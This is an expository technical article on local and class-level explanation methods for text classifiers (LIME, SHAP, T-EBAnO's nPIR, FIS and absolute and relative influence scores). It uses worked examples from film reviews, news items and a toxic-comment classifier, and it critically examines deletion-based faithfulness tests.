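# Absolute and relative influence scores for explaining text classifiers class by class

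## Text classifiers, local explanations and claims about a class

A text classifier is a program that sorts documents into a fixed set of labels. It may mark film reviews as Positive or Negative, or readers' comments on a news site as Clean or Toxic. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn the sorting from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. The network takes a document's words and outputs a probability for each label. The probabilities sum to one, and the label with the highest probability is the prediction. A review with 0.68 for Positive and 0.32 for Negative therefore counts as Positive, as does one with 0.99 and 0.01.

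A classifier's probabilities don't explain its predictions. In *Explaining the Deep Natural Language Processing by Mining Textual Interpretable Features* (2021), Ventura, Greco and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes a text word by word, to separate Clean comments from Toxic ones, and it reached 90% accuracy. The network gave "Politician-1 is an awesome man" (the paper masks a well-known surname) a 0.17 probability of being Toxic, but gave "Politician-1 is an intellectual" a probability of 0.89. Neither sentence is abusive, and the two probabilities don't show why the network scored them so differently.

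### Explaining one prediction

One way to look for the reason behind a prediction is to make a small, controlled change to the input, called a perturbation, and run the model again. The simplest perturbation of a text is to delete some of its words. Ventura and colleagues demonstrate this on a short review: "This film was very awful. I have never seen such a bad movie." Their classifier, the language model BERT with further training on film reviews, labelled the text Negative with a probability of 0.99. Deleting "awful" and "bad" switched the label to Positive, but deleting the whole first sentence left it Negative. These results form a local explanation, an account of which parts of one document moved the model's prediction for that document. Ventura and colleagues measure the size of each effect with the normalized Perturbation Influence Relation (nPIR), which ranges from -1 to 1. The two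 adjectives score 0.998 and the first sentence scores 0.000.

The zero shows that the second sentence is enough by itself to keep the prediction Negative. They go too far in taking it to mean that the deleted sentence is not relevant to the model at all, since that sentence contains "awful", one of the two words whose joint removal flipped the label. When a document makes the same point twice, deleting one of the two statements may change nothing, so the outcome depends on which words the experimenter deletes together.

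Deletion also leaves odd text behind. A review that reads "This film was very" is unlike anything in the training data, and Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* that a model's output may change because the input has become strange rather than because a particular word is missing. Replacing words helps only if the replacements make sense. When Ventura and colleagues substituted antonyms, changing "awful" to "nice" flipped the label, but the same procedure also changed "was" to "differ" and "have" to "lack", which did not affect the prediction and revealed little.

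Two general-purpose methods dominate comparisons in this field. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which makes many random deletions where the example above made a few chosen ones. LIME generates copies of one document, each with a random selection of words missing, and records the classifier's probability for every copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, with one weight per word, by minimising

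$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2.$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's probability for the copy $z$, and $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros recording which words are present. The linear model's estimate is $g(z')$, and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that are close to the original document $x$. The fitted weights are the explanation, and a cap on the number of words keeps it short. A positive weight marks a word that raises the probability of the label, and a negative weight marks one that lowers it. The method works on any model because it needs only the classifier's outputs, but it is slow. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) report in *PLEX* that LIME and similar methods usually need thousands of perturbed sentences per explanation, a heavy burden when the classifier is a large language model. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) survey many fixes to LIME in *Which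 LIME should I trust?* and list among its known faults that repeated runs on the same input can produce different explanations.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a year later, shares out credit by a rule from game theory, the Shapley value. The rule divides a team's winnings among its members according to what each one adds. For a classifier the members are the words, and the winnings are the difference between the output for the actual document and a base value, the output one would expect without knowing any of its words. SHAP considers the words as joining one at a time, notes how much each arrival changes the output, and averages over every possible order of arrival:

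$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr].$$

In this formula $F$ is the set of all words, $S$ is a group of words already present, $f(S)$ is the expected output when only those words are known, and $\phi_i$ is the credit given to word $i$. Suppose a text has two words, "awful" and "bad", and the base probability of Negative is 0.50. Either word alone raises it to 0.90, and both together raise it to 0.99. The first word added contributes 0.40 and the second contributes 0.09, so each word receives the average over both orders, 0.245, and the two credits sum to the full rise of 0.49. Deleting one word from the complete text would lower the probability by only 0.09, so SHAP and single deletions can give very different numbers for the same word in the same model. The number of word groups doubles with each additional word and passes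 a million at twenty words, so in practice software estimates the values from a sample. Lundberg and Lee also proved that a regression like LIME's yields Shapley values for a particular choice of the weights $\pi_x$, but LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb and don't yield Shapley values.

### From one document to a whole class

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between deciding whether to trust one prediction enough to act on it and deciding whether to trust a classifier enough to deploy it. A local explanation helps with the first decision but is weak support for the second, because words that matter a lot in one document may hardly matter across the dataset, and vice versa.

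High accuracy on test data doesn't show that a classifier relies on sensible features, as an example in the LIME paper illustrates. A classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94% of the held-out posts right. LIME's explanation for one post gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the Atheism class. The test posts came from the same source and had the same headers, so the shortcut worked on them too, but it would fail on text from other sources.

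An auditor would want to find this sort of fault before a model is deployed, but reading explanations one at a time is a poor way to find it. Ventura and colleagues analysed 400 film reviews for a single experiment, and a moderation system may handle that many comments in a minute. Ribeiro and colleagues dealt with the volume by selecting a small, varied set of explained predictions for a person to read. The other solution is to add up the local results. *LIMEOUT* (Bhargava, Couceiro and Napoli, 2020) merges LIME explanations into one ranked list for the whole model and checks whether sensitive attributes such as sex, race or marital status rank near the top. If they do, it trains further models without those attributes and combines their predictions. Its experiments use tables of personal and financial data, where a sensitive attribute has its own column. In text, the same attribute may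 appear as dozens of different words, so an auditor needs a list of words to start from.

Ventura and colleagues build one such list for each label. Each list is a class-level explanation, a statement about what drives a model towards one label across a whole dataset. *ProToMEx* (2026) similarly defines a global explanation as a description of the classifier's general behaviour for an entire class, with no reference to a specific instance. Separate lists matter to an auditor because errors differ in their consequences. Some words wrongly push comments towards Toxic, which silences people, and others wrongly push them towards Clean, which lets abuse through. A single list for the whole model would mix the two.

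Some classes are hard to explain this way. Balkır and colleagues point out that it is hard to say why an ordinary remark about wanting coffee is not hate speech, so they explain only the hateful predictions and treat the neutral class as a background. A method that prints a list of words for every label will print one for the neutral label even if no words drive the model towards it.

### Three questions about a class

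The phrase "these words drive the Toxic label" can answer at least three questions, and the answers need not agree:

- Which words often support the class?
- Which words set the class apart from the other classes?
- Which words would change the model's predictions if someone altered them?

Suppose a classifier sorts restaurant reviews into Positive and Negative, and an analyst has a local explanation for each review. In this invented example, "waiter" supports Negative in 300 reviews and Positive in 280, while "inedible" supports Negative in 40 and Positive in none. "Waiter" is the stronger Negative word if the analyst counts only support for Negative, but "inedible" leads by 40 to 20 if the analyst subtracts support for Positive. Neither score shows whether the predictions would change if the reviewers had written "server" instead of "waiter". If the local method deletes words in groups,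 "waiter" may appear in the explanations because it was deleted along with words such as "rude" in the complaints and "charming" in the praise. In that case, replacing it with "server" might change no predictions.

Ventura and colleagues use the Global Absolute Influence to score frequent support for a class and the Global Relative Influence to score what distinguishes it from other classes. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) also scores what distinguishes a class. It takes the probability of a feature's value in the target class and subtracts its probability in all the other classes. This calculation uses the data without further queries to the classifier, so it can pick out a feature that distinguishes the classes without showing that the model depends on it, whereas a score based on deletions at least uses the model's response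 to them.

The question about altered words needs the most care, because an "important" word can be necessary for a prediction or sufficient for it. Balkır and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sentence "I hate women". In a good hate speech classifier, the word "women" should be fairly necessary, because the sentence is no longer hate speech if "oranges" replaces it. It should not be sufficient, because merely mentioning women is harmless. To measure necessity, they replace the word along with random selections of other words and record how often the prediction changes. To measure sufficiency, they keep the word, replace others, and record how often the classifier still predicts hate speech. A text generator trained on neutral posts supplies the replacements, which avoids most of the broken sentences that deletion produces.

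They applied the two measures to six BERT classifiers, using explicitly hateful test sentences about women and about Muslims, then checked how the same classifiers handled neutral or friendly sentences that mention these groups. Two of the classifiers, trained to flag abuse on different collections of posts, had almost the same average SHAP value for the word "Muslims", 0.39 and 0.37, but their sufficiency scores were 0.82 and 0.41. The first classifier wrongly flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims, and the second 22%. An auditor with only the SHAP averages would have judged the two about equally biased. LIME did worse, giving the word an average weight slightly below zero for another classifier with a 78% false alarm rate. Six classifiers and two groups make a small sample, and the test sentences come from templates, but the sufficiency scores tracked the classifiers' behaviour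 on the harmless sentences, which are a separate check.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason for caution as well. It studies methods whose credits sum to the difference between the output and a baseline, as SHAP's do, and which treat separate additive effects separately. It proves that, for reasonably flexible models, such credits can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model responds when a feature changes. Increasing a feature with a positive credit may not raise the output, and the model may still use a feature with a credit of zero. Repeatedly querying the model with the change in question can do better. The proofs assume continuous inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect them to carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. A word that is either present or absent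 has only two, so the theorem does not transfer directly to deletion, and the experiments used tables and images, not text. The advice to query the model still holds for an auditor who wants to know whether a group's name triggers the Toxic label. The auditor can put the name into harmless sentences, take it out again, and compare the predictions.

### Words that classes share

Ventura and colleagues distinguish two kinds of concept, and the restaurant example contains both. "Waiter" is an inter-class concept because it influences several classes, in this case Positive and Negative. "Inedible" is an intra-class concept because its influence is largely confined to one class. Whether a word is inter-class or intra-class depends on the particular model and dataset, not on the language. If waiters appeared only in complaints, a classifier trained on the collection might well treat "waiter" as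 a purely Negative word, which an auditor would want to know.

In practice, the "concepts" the method counts are lemmas, the dictionary forms of words, so "waiter" and "waiters" add to a single score. This prevents a word's influence from being split over several entries. Synonyms are still counted separately, so "waiter" and "server" are two concepts however similarly the model treats them. The method also combines different uses of a word, so "good" in "not good" adds to the same total as "good" in "good food". Other tools use "concept" for something broader. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models, also lists concepts by class with an importance score for each, but its entries for a Sports class are short descriptions of patterns across texts, such as summaries built around games, scores and highlights.

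## Scoring one document: word clusters and the effect of deleting them

T-EBAnO (Text-Explaining Black-box Models), a method by Ventura and colleagues, measures the effect of words in single documents, then sums over documents to score each word for a class. For each document, it sorts the words into groups, deletes one group at a time, and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls. *Trusting deep learning natural-language models via local and global explanations* (Ventura, Greco and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of these steps and tests them on several classifiers.

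Deleting one word from a long review rarely changes the prediction much, and a text of 100 words contains about $10^{30}$ possible groups of words, far too many to try. T-EBAnO therefore tests only three kinds of group: all the words of one part of speech (the adjectives, for example), whole sentences, and clusters of words that the model represents similarly. The class-level scores use only the clusters, because the other two kinds of group don't depend on the model under study.

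### How the clusters form

Inside a neural network each word is a vector, a list of numbers that the network recalculates from layer to layer. In BERT's late layers the vector also reflects the surrounding words, so "bad" has one vector in "a bad movie" and another in "not so bad". For a BERT classifier the procedure runs as follows:

1. T-EBAnO takes each word's vector from the last four of BERT's twelve layers and adds the four together. BERT splits some words into pieces, so T-EBAnO also averages the pieces to get back to whole words. The result is 768 numbers per word.
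2. Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens each list to a few numbers that preserve most of the differences between the words.
3. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, places K centres among the words and assigns every word to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its words, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. T-EBAnO deletes one cluster from the text, runs the classifier on what remains, puts the cluster back and moves on to the next.

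Ventura and colleagues use four layers because they expect the last one alone to be too specific and the early ones too general. The right number of clusters is unknown in advance, so T-EBAnO repeats the clustering and the deletions for every K from 2 to

$$K_{\max}=\sqrt{n+1},$$

rounded to a whole number, where $n$ is the number of words. A nine-word text gets up to three clusters and a 100-word text up to ten. For the longer text that makes 2 + 3 + … + 10 = 54 clusters, and so 54 runs of the classifier, plus further runs for pairs of clusters. LIME made 5,000 perturbations per document when Ventura and colleagues compared the two methods.

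Unlike LIME, T-EBAnO needs the classifier's internal vectors, so an auditor who can reach a model only through a web service can't build the clusters.

The clusters also depend more on the classifier in some networks than in others. For the LSTM that sorts comments into Clean and Toxic, T-EBAnO takes the vectors from the embedding layer, a lookup table with 300 numbers for each word. Ventura and colleagues based this table on GloVe, a published collection of word vectors. Each word has the same vector wherever it occurs, and the clustering doesn't use the two later layers, which read words in context. The clusters in toxic comments therefore reflect which words are alike in general use more than how this classifier processes them. "Inner knowledge" of the model is a better description of BERT's clusters than of the LSTM's.

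Words with similar vectors need not push a prediction in the same direction. "Good" and "bad" occur in similar sentences, so they may well share a cluster. Deleting that cluster would then remove support for both the positive and negative labels, and the two effects would partly cancel.

### From a fall in probability to a score

Let $p_o$ be the probability of the predicted label for the original text and $p_f$ its probability after the deletion. The influence score is

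$$\text{nPIR}=\operatorname{softsign}\left[(p_o-p_f)\left(\frac{p_o}{p_f}+\frac{p_f}{p_o}\right)\right],\qquad \operatorname{softsign}(x)=\frac{x}{1+|x|}.$$

The difference $p_o-p_f$ is the fall in probability, and it determines the sign of the score. The score is positive if the deleted words supported the label and negative if they worked against it. The sum of the two ratios measures relative change. It equals 2 when the probability stays the same and grows as the two values move apart in either direction. Ventura and colleagues include it because the difference alone understates changes between small probabilities. Softsign then maps the product of the difference and the sum into the range from -1 to 1. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 and a fall from 0.10 to 0.01 both have a difference of 0.09, but the first scores 0.15 and the second scores 0.48.

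Suppose a deletion lowers a review's class probability from 0.99 to 0.10. The difference is 0.89 and the two ratios sum to 10.00, so the product is 8.90 and the score is 8.90/9.90, or about 0.90. A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 gives 0.30 × 2.17 = 0.65, and the score is 0.65/1.65, or about 0.39. For very small changes, the score is roughly twice the fall. For large changes, it levels off. A fall from 0.99 to 0.01 scores 0.99, only 0.09 more than the fall to 0.10. In the previous section's example, "awful" and "bad" scored 0.998, which means that deleting them lowered the probability of Negative to about 0.002.

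Ventura and colleagues call a cluster of words highly influential if it scores 0.5 or more. A cluster can reach that threshold without changing the predicted label. If the probability starts at 0.99, the score reaches 0.5 when deleting the cluster lowers the probability to about 0.56, but with two classes the label changes only below 0.50. For predictions that start below about 0.92, the label changes before the score reaches 0.5. A cluster whose deletion takes a review from 0.99 to 0.55 therefore scores 0.51 and leaves the label unchanged, while one that takes a review from 0.68 to 0.45 changes the label but scores only 0.33. When T-EBAnO later sums scores over documents, the first cluster adds more to the total. As a result, a classifier that nearly always assigns very high probabilities will tend to produce higher scores than an otherwise similar one that assigns lower probabilities.

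### Choosing one cluster

The deletions leave dozens of scored clusters for one document, and T-EBAnO has to pick one to show. The highest nPIR alone would be a poor guide, because deleting most of a text will often ruin any prediction. The feature informative score (FIS) therefore rewards small clusters as well:

$$\text{FIS}=\max\left(0.6\,\text{nPIR}+0.4\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right),\;0\right),$$

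where $k$ is the number of words in the cluster. T-EBAnO keeps the value of K whose best cluster has the highest FIS, and presents that cluster as the explanation.

Ventura and colleagues work through the nine-word text "Yesterday I saw a movie that positively surprised me", which their classifier labelled Positive with a probability of about 0.99:

| Number of clusters (K) | Words in the cluster | nPIR | FIS |
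|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.990 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.001 | 0.134 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.999 | 0.911 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.001 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.000 | 0.267 |

The two-word cluster has the highest score, 0.6 × 0.999 + 0.4 × 7/9 = 0.911. (The article prints 0.228 for the four-word cluster, but the formula gives 0.223, which doesn't change the choice.) With two clusters, three words had almost all the influence, and the finer division shows that two of the nine words are enough.

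The last row of the table shows a weakness in the formula, which gives a cluster with no influence a score of 0.267 just for being short. In a long text, a single irrelevant word would score nearly 0.4. If no cluster moves the prediction, the formula still ranks one first, likely the smallest. Readers have to check the nPIR as well before treating the top-ranked cluster as a reason for the prediction.

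The weights 0.6 and 0.4 are a matter of judgement. Ventura and colleagues tried seven settings on 512 news items and found no clearly best value. With a weight of 0.2 on influence, clusters covered 11% of the text on average and had a mean nPIR of 0.31. These figures were 21% and 0.54 at a weight of 0.4, 25% and 0.61 at 0.6, and 31% and 0.64 at 0.8. They suggest that 0.4 would also work. The length of an explanation depends partly on this weight, so a long cluster is weak evidence that a model relies on many words.

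A cluster can also include words that contribute nothing. In the review of the "very awful" film, T-EBAnO's cluster was "was", "awful", "bad" and "movie", with an nPIR of 0.984. The two adjectives alone scored 0.998, so also deleting "was" and "movie" did not increase the effect, yet both words share the cluster's score. A person reading one explanation can easily spot such words, but a program that adds up thousands of clusters does not filter them out. Because "movie" occurs in many film reviews, its unearned scores can add up.

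### Tests of the local explanations

Ventura and colleagues compared T-EBAnO with LIME and SHAP on IMDB film reviews and on AG News, a set of short news items in four topic classes. They trained a new BERT classifier for each dataset, with an accuracy of 93% on the reviews and 95% on the news. They then deleted the words that each method marked as most important and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted label.

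| Dataset | Share of words deleted | T-EBAnO | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | about 20% | 71% | 48% | 59% |
| AG News | about 30% | 75% | 60% | 61% |

T-EBAnO was also faster than LIME and SHAP. On one processor, it took 38 seconds per film review, compared with 304 for LIME and 484 for SHAP. On the short news items, it took 4 seconds, compared with 239 for LIME and 16 for SHAP. Ventura and colleagues describe the difference as one to two orders of magnitude, which overstates the gap with SHAP on news, where T-EBAnO was four times as fast.

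They conclude that T-EBAnO's explanations are more faithful than LIME's and SHAP's, but the test is not neutral enough to support this. T-EBAnO deletes groups of words and looks for large falls in probability, and the test then deletes those words and measures the fall. LIME and SHAP estimate each word's contribution over many different combinations of words, so neither looks directly for the group whose removal from a text lowers the probability most.

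Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, show how much a direct search can gain. One of their methods tries random sets of words and keeps the set that scores best on the test itself. With ordinary BERT classifiers and about 1,000 runs per explanation for each method, this random search produced larger drops than LIME on two of five datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the drop was 55.8 points for random search, 52.0 for LIME and 72.8 for a more careful search. Hase and colleagues consider it fine to optimise for the test as long as the model has learned to handle incomplete texts. If "important" simply means "most damaging when removed", T-EBAnO's lead is real and useful. It is good evidence that the search is efficient, but weaker evidence that the clusters describe the model's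 reasoning better.

The amount of text deleted also matters. Ventura and colleagues gave LIME and SHAP the average share of words that T-EBAnO marked, but T-EBAnO's own share varied by document and could be larger where more words were needed. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a related problem in a test that blanks out each word with a probability that depends on its importance score. Methods with higher average scores kept more of the text and could look better for that reason alone. Huang and Chan correct for this by rescaling every method's scores so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. To rule out a similar advantage for T-EBAnO, a comparison with LIME and SHAP would need all three methods to delete the same number of words from any given document.

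Even a fair version of the test would show only whether the marked words are necessary for the prediction, which is one part of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of methods that score words or other inputs, lists the drop after deletion as one of several measures that are not equivalent. Another is whether the prediction stays the same when only the marked words are kept, which tests whether they are sufficient.

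The comparison with random groups is more informative, because T-EBAnO and the random baseline select their explanations by the same formula. Ventura and colleagues drew five random groups of every size, from one word up to 80% of the text, and picked the best by FIS. They did this for 512 film reviews and 512 news items, with roughly 460 random groups per review and 185 per news item. The random groups typically had little influence, with an average nPIR of 0.10 on reviews and 0.07 on news. Among the groups that reached an nPIR of 0.9, the clusters were shorter than the random groups. On film reviews, three quarters of these clusters contained less than 35% of the words, while three quarters of the random groups contained up to 55%. The figures for news were 50% and 70%. Clustering was also about six times as fast on reviews. The model's vectors evidently help find compact groups, although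 a quarter of the very influential clusters in news items contained half the text or more.

Ventura and colleagues also surveyed 108 computer science researchers and students, who rated 40 explanations, one influential and one neutral group of words from each of 20 texts. The possible ratings were "Very Relevant", "Relevant" and "Not Relevant", and the average ratings largely followed the nPIR. Participants agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

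The classifiers had labelled all 20 texts correctly. Someone who knows that an item belongs under Sport can pick out "marathon" as relevant without knowing anything about the model, so the ratings show that the explanations look sensible to readers. They can't show whether the explanations match the model's behaviour when it is odd, and auditors most need explanations for wrong predictions. The choice between a highly influential group and a neutral one was also easy. Comparing groups with intermediate scores, such as 0.3 and 0.6, would have tested the scale itself.

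These evaluations all test explanations of single documents. They do not cover the absolute and relative influence scores, which need separate tests.

### Evidence that appears twice

The first sentence of the "very awful" review scored 0.000 because the second sentence made the same point. Such redundancy matters for statements about a class because it may affect the clearest documents most.

A reviewer who hated a film tends to say so more than once, so deleting one complaint leaves others that support the same classification, and the deleted complaint gets a low score. In a lukewarm review with only one decisive adjective, that adjective gets a high score.

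To check whether its tests can detect a known cause, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares sentences with copies that lack one sentiment word. It avoids the problem by using only sentences with exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words, since a second such word would still carry the sentiment after the first was deleted. But an auditor can't apply the same filter to ordinary film reviews without discarding most of them.

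T-EBAnO's clusters partly solve this problem. Words such as "awful" and "bad" have similar vectors, so K-means tends to put them together and one deletion removes both. Deleting pairs of groups is a further safeguard. In 400 film reviews, single clusters reached an nPIR of 0.5 in 75% of the documents, and adding pairs raised this to 86%. The gain was much larger for parts of speech, from 33% to 70%, and smaller for sentences, from 22% to 30%. These percentages could not have fallen, because the second count included the single groups as well as the pairs.

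Deleting two groups of words together can reveal an effect that deleting each group alone misses. BERT gave a long review of a film with Barbara Stanwyck the label Negative with a probability of 0.99. Deleting all the adjectives scored 0.003 and deleting all the verbs scored 0.137, but deleting both scored 0.915 and flipped the label. Ventura and colleagues read this as a sign that the model took the whole context into account. Redundancy explains it equally well, since either the adjectives or the verbs may have been enough to keep the label when the other was deleted.

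Pairs still miss evidence spread over three or more clusters. In 14% of the film reviews no cluster or pair of clusters reached 0.5, and in 10% nothing did, not even parts of speech or sentences. Larger combinations would recover some of these cases, but they would require many more runs and leave less of the original text.

### Text unlike the training data

A review with its adjectives and verbs deleted no longer reads like normal English, so its score may partly reflect how unusual the input is, a problem Balkır and colleagues warn about.

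One of T-EBAnO's examples is hard to interpret for this reason. BERT wrongly labelled a favourable film review Negative, again with a probability of 0.99. The cluster T-EBAnO chose was two occurrences of the word "there", and deleting them flipped the label, giving an nPIR of 0.651. Ventura and colleagues conclude that a prediction that depends on such a word should not be trusted. But the deletion also made the sentence "How many movies are there that you can think of" ungrammatical. The label may have flipped because the model relied on "there" or because the deletion damaged the sentence.

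Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, describes this as a general difficulty. When deleting important features has an unexpected result, the explanation may be wrong, or the model may be giving a confident but worthless answer on a damaged input. In one of his examples, LIME correctly marks a bird's body as important in a photograph, yet the classifier still predicts "bird" after blanking out the body. A drop test would count this against LIME even though the classifier made the mistake.

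Sometimes the damage done by deleting words is itself evidence for the other label. Ventura and colleagues applied T-EBAnO to classifiers that judge whether a sentence is grammatical. For sentences labelled Unacceptable, the clusters tended to be short and to contain the error. For sentences labelled Acceptable, they usually took in most of the text. Ventura and colleagues find this reasonable, since a sentence is correct only if all its words are. A simpler explanation is that removing words from a correct sentence usually makes it ungrammatical, so a good classifier should change its answer. A high score then reflects the effect of the deletion on the sentence and is little evidence of which words the classifier had relied on.

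Researchers knew of such problems before T-EBAnO. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a text for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. On average, 1.5 words of the second sentence remained. A model that had labelled "Two man is dancing on the street" a contradiction gave the same answer for "dancing" alone, and its confidence fell only from 0.98 to 0.71. When people were given the shortened sentences, their accuracy on pairs in which the original second sentence followed from the first dropped from 76% to 28%.

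A deletion score near zero is therefore ambiguous even without redundancy. The model may stay confident because it doesn't need the deleted words, or because it has never learned to be unsure about fragments. Feng and colleagues also found that the importance of the remaining words could shift abruptly. In one question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed one seemingly unimportant word. Their models predate BERT. Further training to be uncertain about fragments lengthened the remnants slightly, to 2.2 words on the sentence task, without reducing accuracy.

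Hase and colleagues explain the problem more exactly. They accept that when a trained model's confidence falls after a deletion, the deletion caused the fall. But the model was trained on whole texts, so its response to a text with gaps depends partly on accidents, such as its random starting weights. They object that people don't expect an explanation to reflect such accidents.

One study compared five ways of removing words by deleting the same random words each time and measuring how much accuracy the classifiers lost. Cutting the words out, as T-EBAnO does, was up to 4.7 points worse than making BERT-like models ignore the positions those words occupied. Filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. Training the classifiers on incomplete copies of each text as well as the originals worked far better. It lowered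 accuracy on whole texts by 0.7 points and raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words.

The same training lowered the results of the drop test by as much as 24 points, so much of an apparent effect can depend on how a classifier handles gaps in the text. That figure probably overestimates the distortion, because training on incomplete texts also teaches a classifier to reach its answer from few words, which partly explains the smaller drop. Retraining is also of limited use to an auditor, because it produces a different classifier from the one in use, which the auditor has to report on.

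Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the classifier as it is and correct its outputs. They start from the finding that removing features can push predictions systematically towards one class, which matters a great deal for class-level lists. In their brain-scan example, blanking out irrelevant parts of the image moved predictions from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. They measure this skew by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class before and after random removals, and report that the skew depends strongly on the share of the input removed.

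Their correction multiplies the classifier's raw outputs by a small matrix and adds a constant for each class. They fit a separate correction for each share of the input removed, so that the corrected answers for incomplete inputs match the original answers for complete ones as closely as possible. This takes little compute and needs no access to the inside of the model. It reduced the skew for a language model answering medical questions, and it improved LIME and SHAP explanations on brain scans. But every input with the same share missing gets the same correction, so the method can remove an average skew without showing whether a particular missing word was real evidence. The tests on text replaced missing words with a placeholder, whereas T-EBAnO deletes the words and puts nothing in their place.

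Such a skew would affect the two classes unequally. Suppose that removing a fifth of any review shifts 0.10 of probability from Negative to Positive, whichever words are removed. For a Negative review, the probability of Negative then falls from 0.90 to 0.80, and an irrelevant cluster scores 0.17. For a Positive review, the probability of Positive rises from 0.85 to 0.95, and an irrelevant cluster scores -0.17. The absolute influence adds up only positive scores, so in documents without a stronger cluster, irrelevant words would gain absolute influence for Negative but not for Positive. The random groups that Ventura and colleagues drew for their baseline could give a first indication of whether this happens. Their scores averaged 0.10 across all film reviews, and a large difference between the averages for reviews labelled Negative and Positive would be a warning sign.

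## Toxic comments: insults, identity words and an unexplained class

The first of T-EBAnO's two main experiments uses the LSTM that sorts comments into Clean and Toxic with 90% accuracy. Ventura and colleagues took the comments from Civil Comments, a collection of readers' posts on English-language news sites. The Toxic label covers threats, obscenity, insults, sexually explicit remarks and attacks on people's identity. The researchers analysed 2,250 comments, 1,121 Toxic and 1,129 Clean, and made almost 160,000 local explanations, about 70 per comment.

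To score words for a class, T-EBAnO takes the word cluster with the highest nPIR in each comment and gives that score to every word in the cluster. A word's absolute influence on a class is the sum of its positive nPIR scores, divided by the number of comments predicted as that class. For Toxic, "stupid" has the highest value (0.31), followed by the politician's surname, masked as "Politician-1" (0.28), "people" (0.26), "idiot" (0.17) and "white" (0.15). A single nPIR can't exceed 1, so 0.31 suggests that "stupid" was in the top-scoring word cluster of about a third or more of the Toxic comments. The values for Clean are far lower: 0.04 for "the", 0.02 for "people", and 0.01 each for "and", "if" and "like".

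A word's relative influence on a class is its absolute influence on that class minus its influence on the other class, or zero if the result is negative. For Toxic, it is 0.31 for "stupid", 0.28 for Politician-1, 0.17 for "idiot" and 0.12 for "ignorant". Several words for groups of people also have positive scores, with 0.15 for "white", 0.10 each for "woman" and "black", and 0.06 for "gay". For "stupid", "idiot", "white" and Politician-1, the relative score equals the absolute score to two decimals. These words have so little influence on Clean that the relative score adds almost no information to the absolute score.

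### Why most Clean comments have no explanation

Ventura and colleagues counted the comments in which deleting a group of words, or a pair of groups, gave an nPIR of at least 0.5, their threshold for a highly influential group.

| Words deleted | Toxic comments | Clean comments |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 98% | 8% |
| Sentences | 76% | 2% |
| Word clusters | 98% | 12% |
| Any of the three | 99% | 15% |

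They suggest that Clean is a default class, which the model assigns unless particular words mark a comment as toxic, so no pattern of words represents Clean.

A made-up classifier shows how a default produces such a table. Suppose it gives any text without warning signs a 0.05 probability of being Toxic, and "stupid" raises this to 0.95. Deleting "stupid" from a Toxic comment brings the probability back to 0.05, for an nPIR of 0.94. A Clean comment has no comparable word, so the probability of Clean stays at 0.95 whichever word is deleted, and every deletion scores zero.

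Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, built a default into their classifier on purpose. It detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments with two networks, one that selects words and one that makes a prediction from the selected words alone. If the first network selects nothing, the output depends only on a constant $b$ in the last layer, the bias term:

$$P(\text{attack})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b}}.$$

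With the usual random starting value for $b$, this probability is about 0.5. Carton and colleagues argue that it should be close to zero, because a comment without attacks may contain no evidence of anything. They set $b$ to -2.94, which lowers the probability to 0.05, and the model's performance improved.

It is still a hypothesis that the LSTM predicts Clean by default. Clean comments might instead contain many words that each support Clean a little, so that deleting one group of them doesn't change the prediction. An auditor could test this by deleting increasing random shares of a Clean comment until no text is left. If the probability of Clean stays high throughout, Clean is the default label, and if it falls steadily, the evidence is spread over many words.

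If Clean is a default, its word list describes an unusual minority of Clean comments. Word clusters reached the threshold in only 12% of them, about 135 texts. With two classes, a deletion that lowers the probability of Clean must raise that of Toxic. Either the deleted words were keeping the probability of Toxic down, as "not" would in "you are not stupid", or the deletion damaged the text. The high rank of "the" fits damaged text better, or simply reflects large clusters with many common words, so it is not evidence that "the" makes a comment polite.

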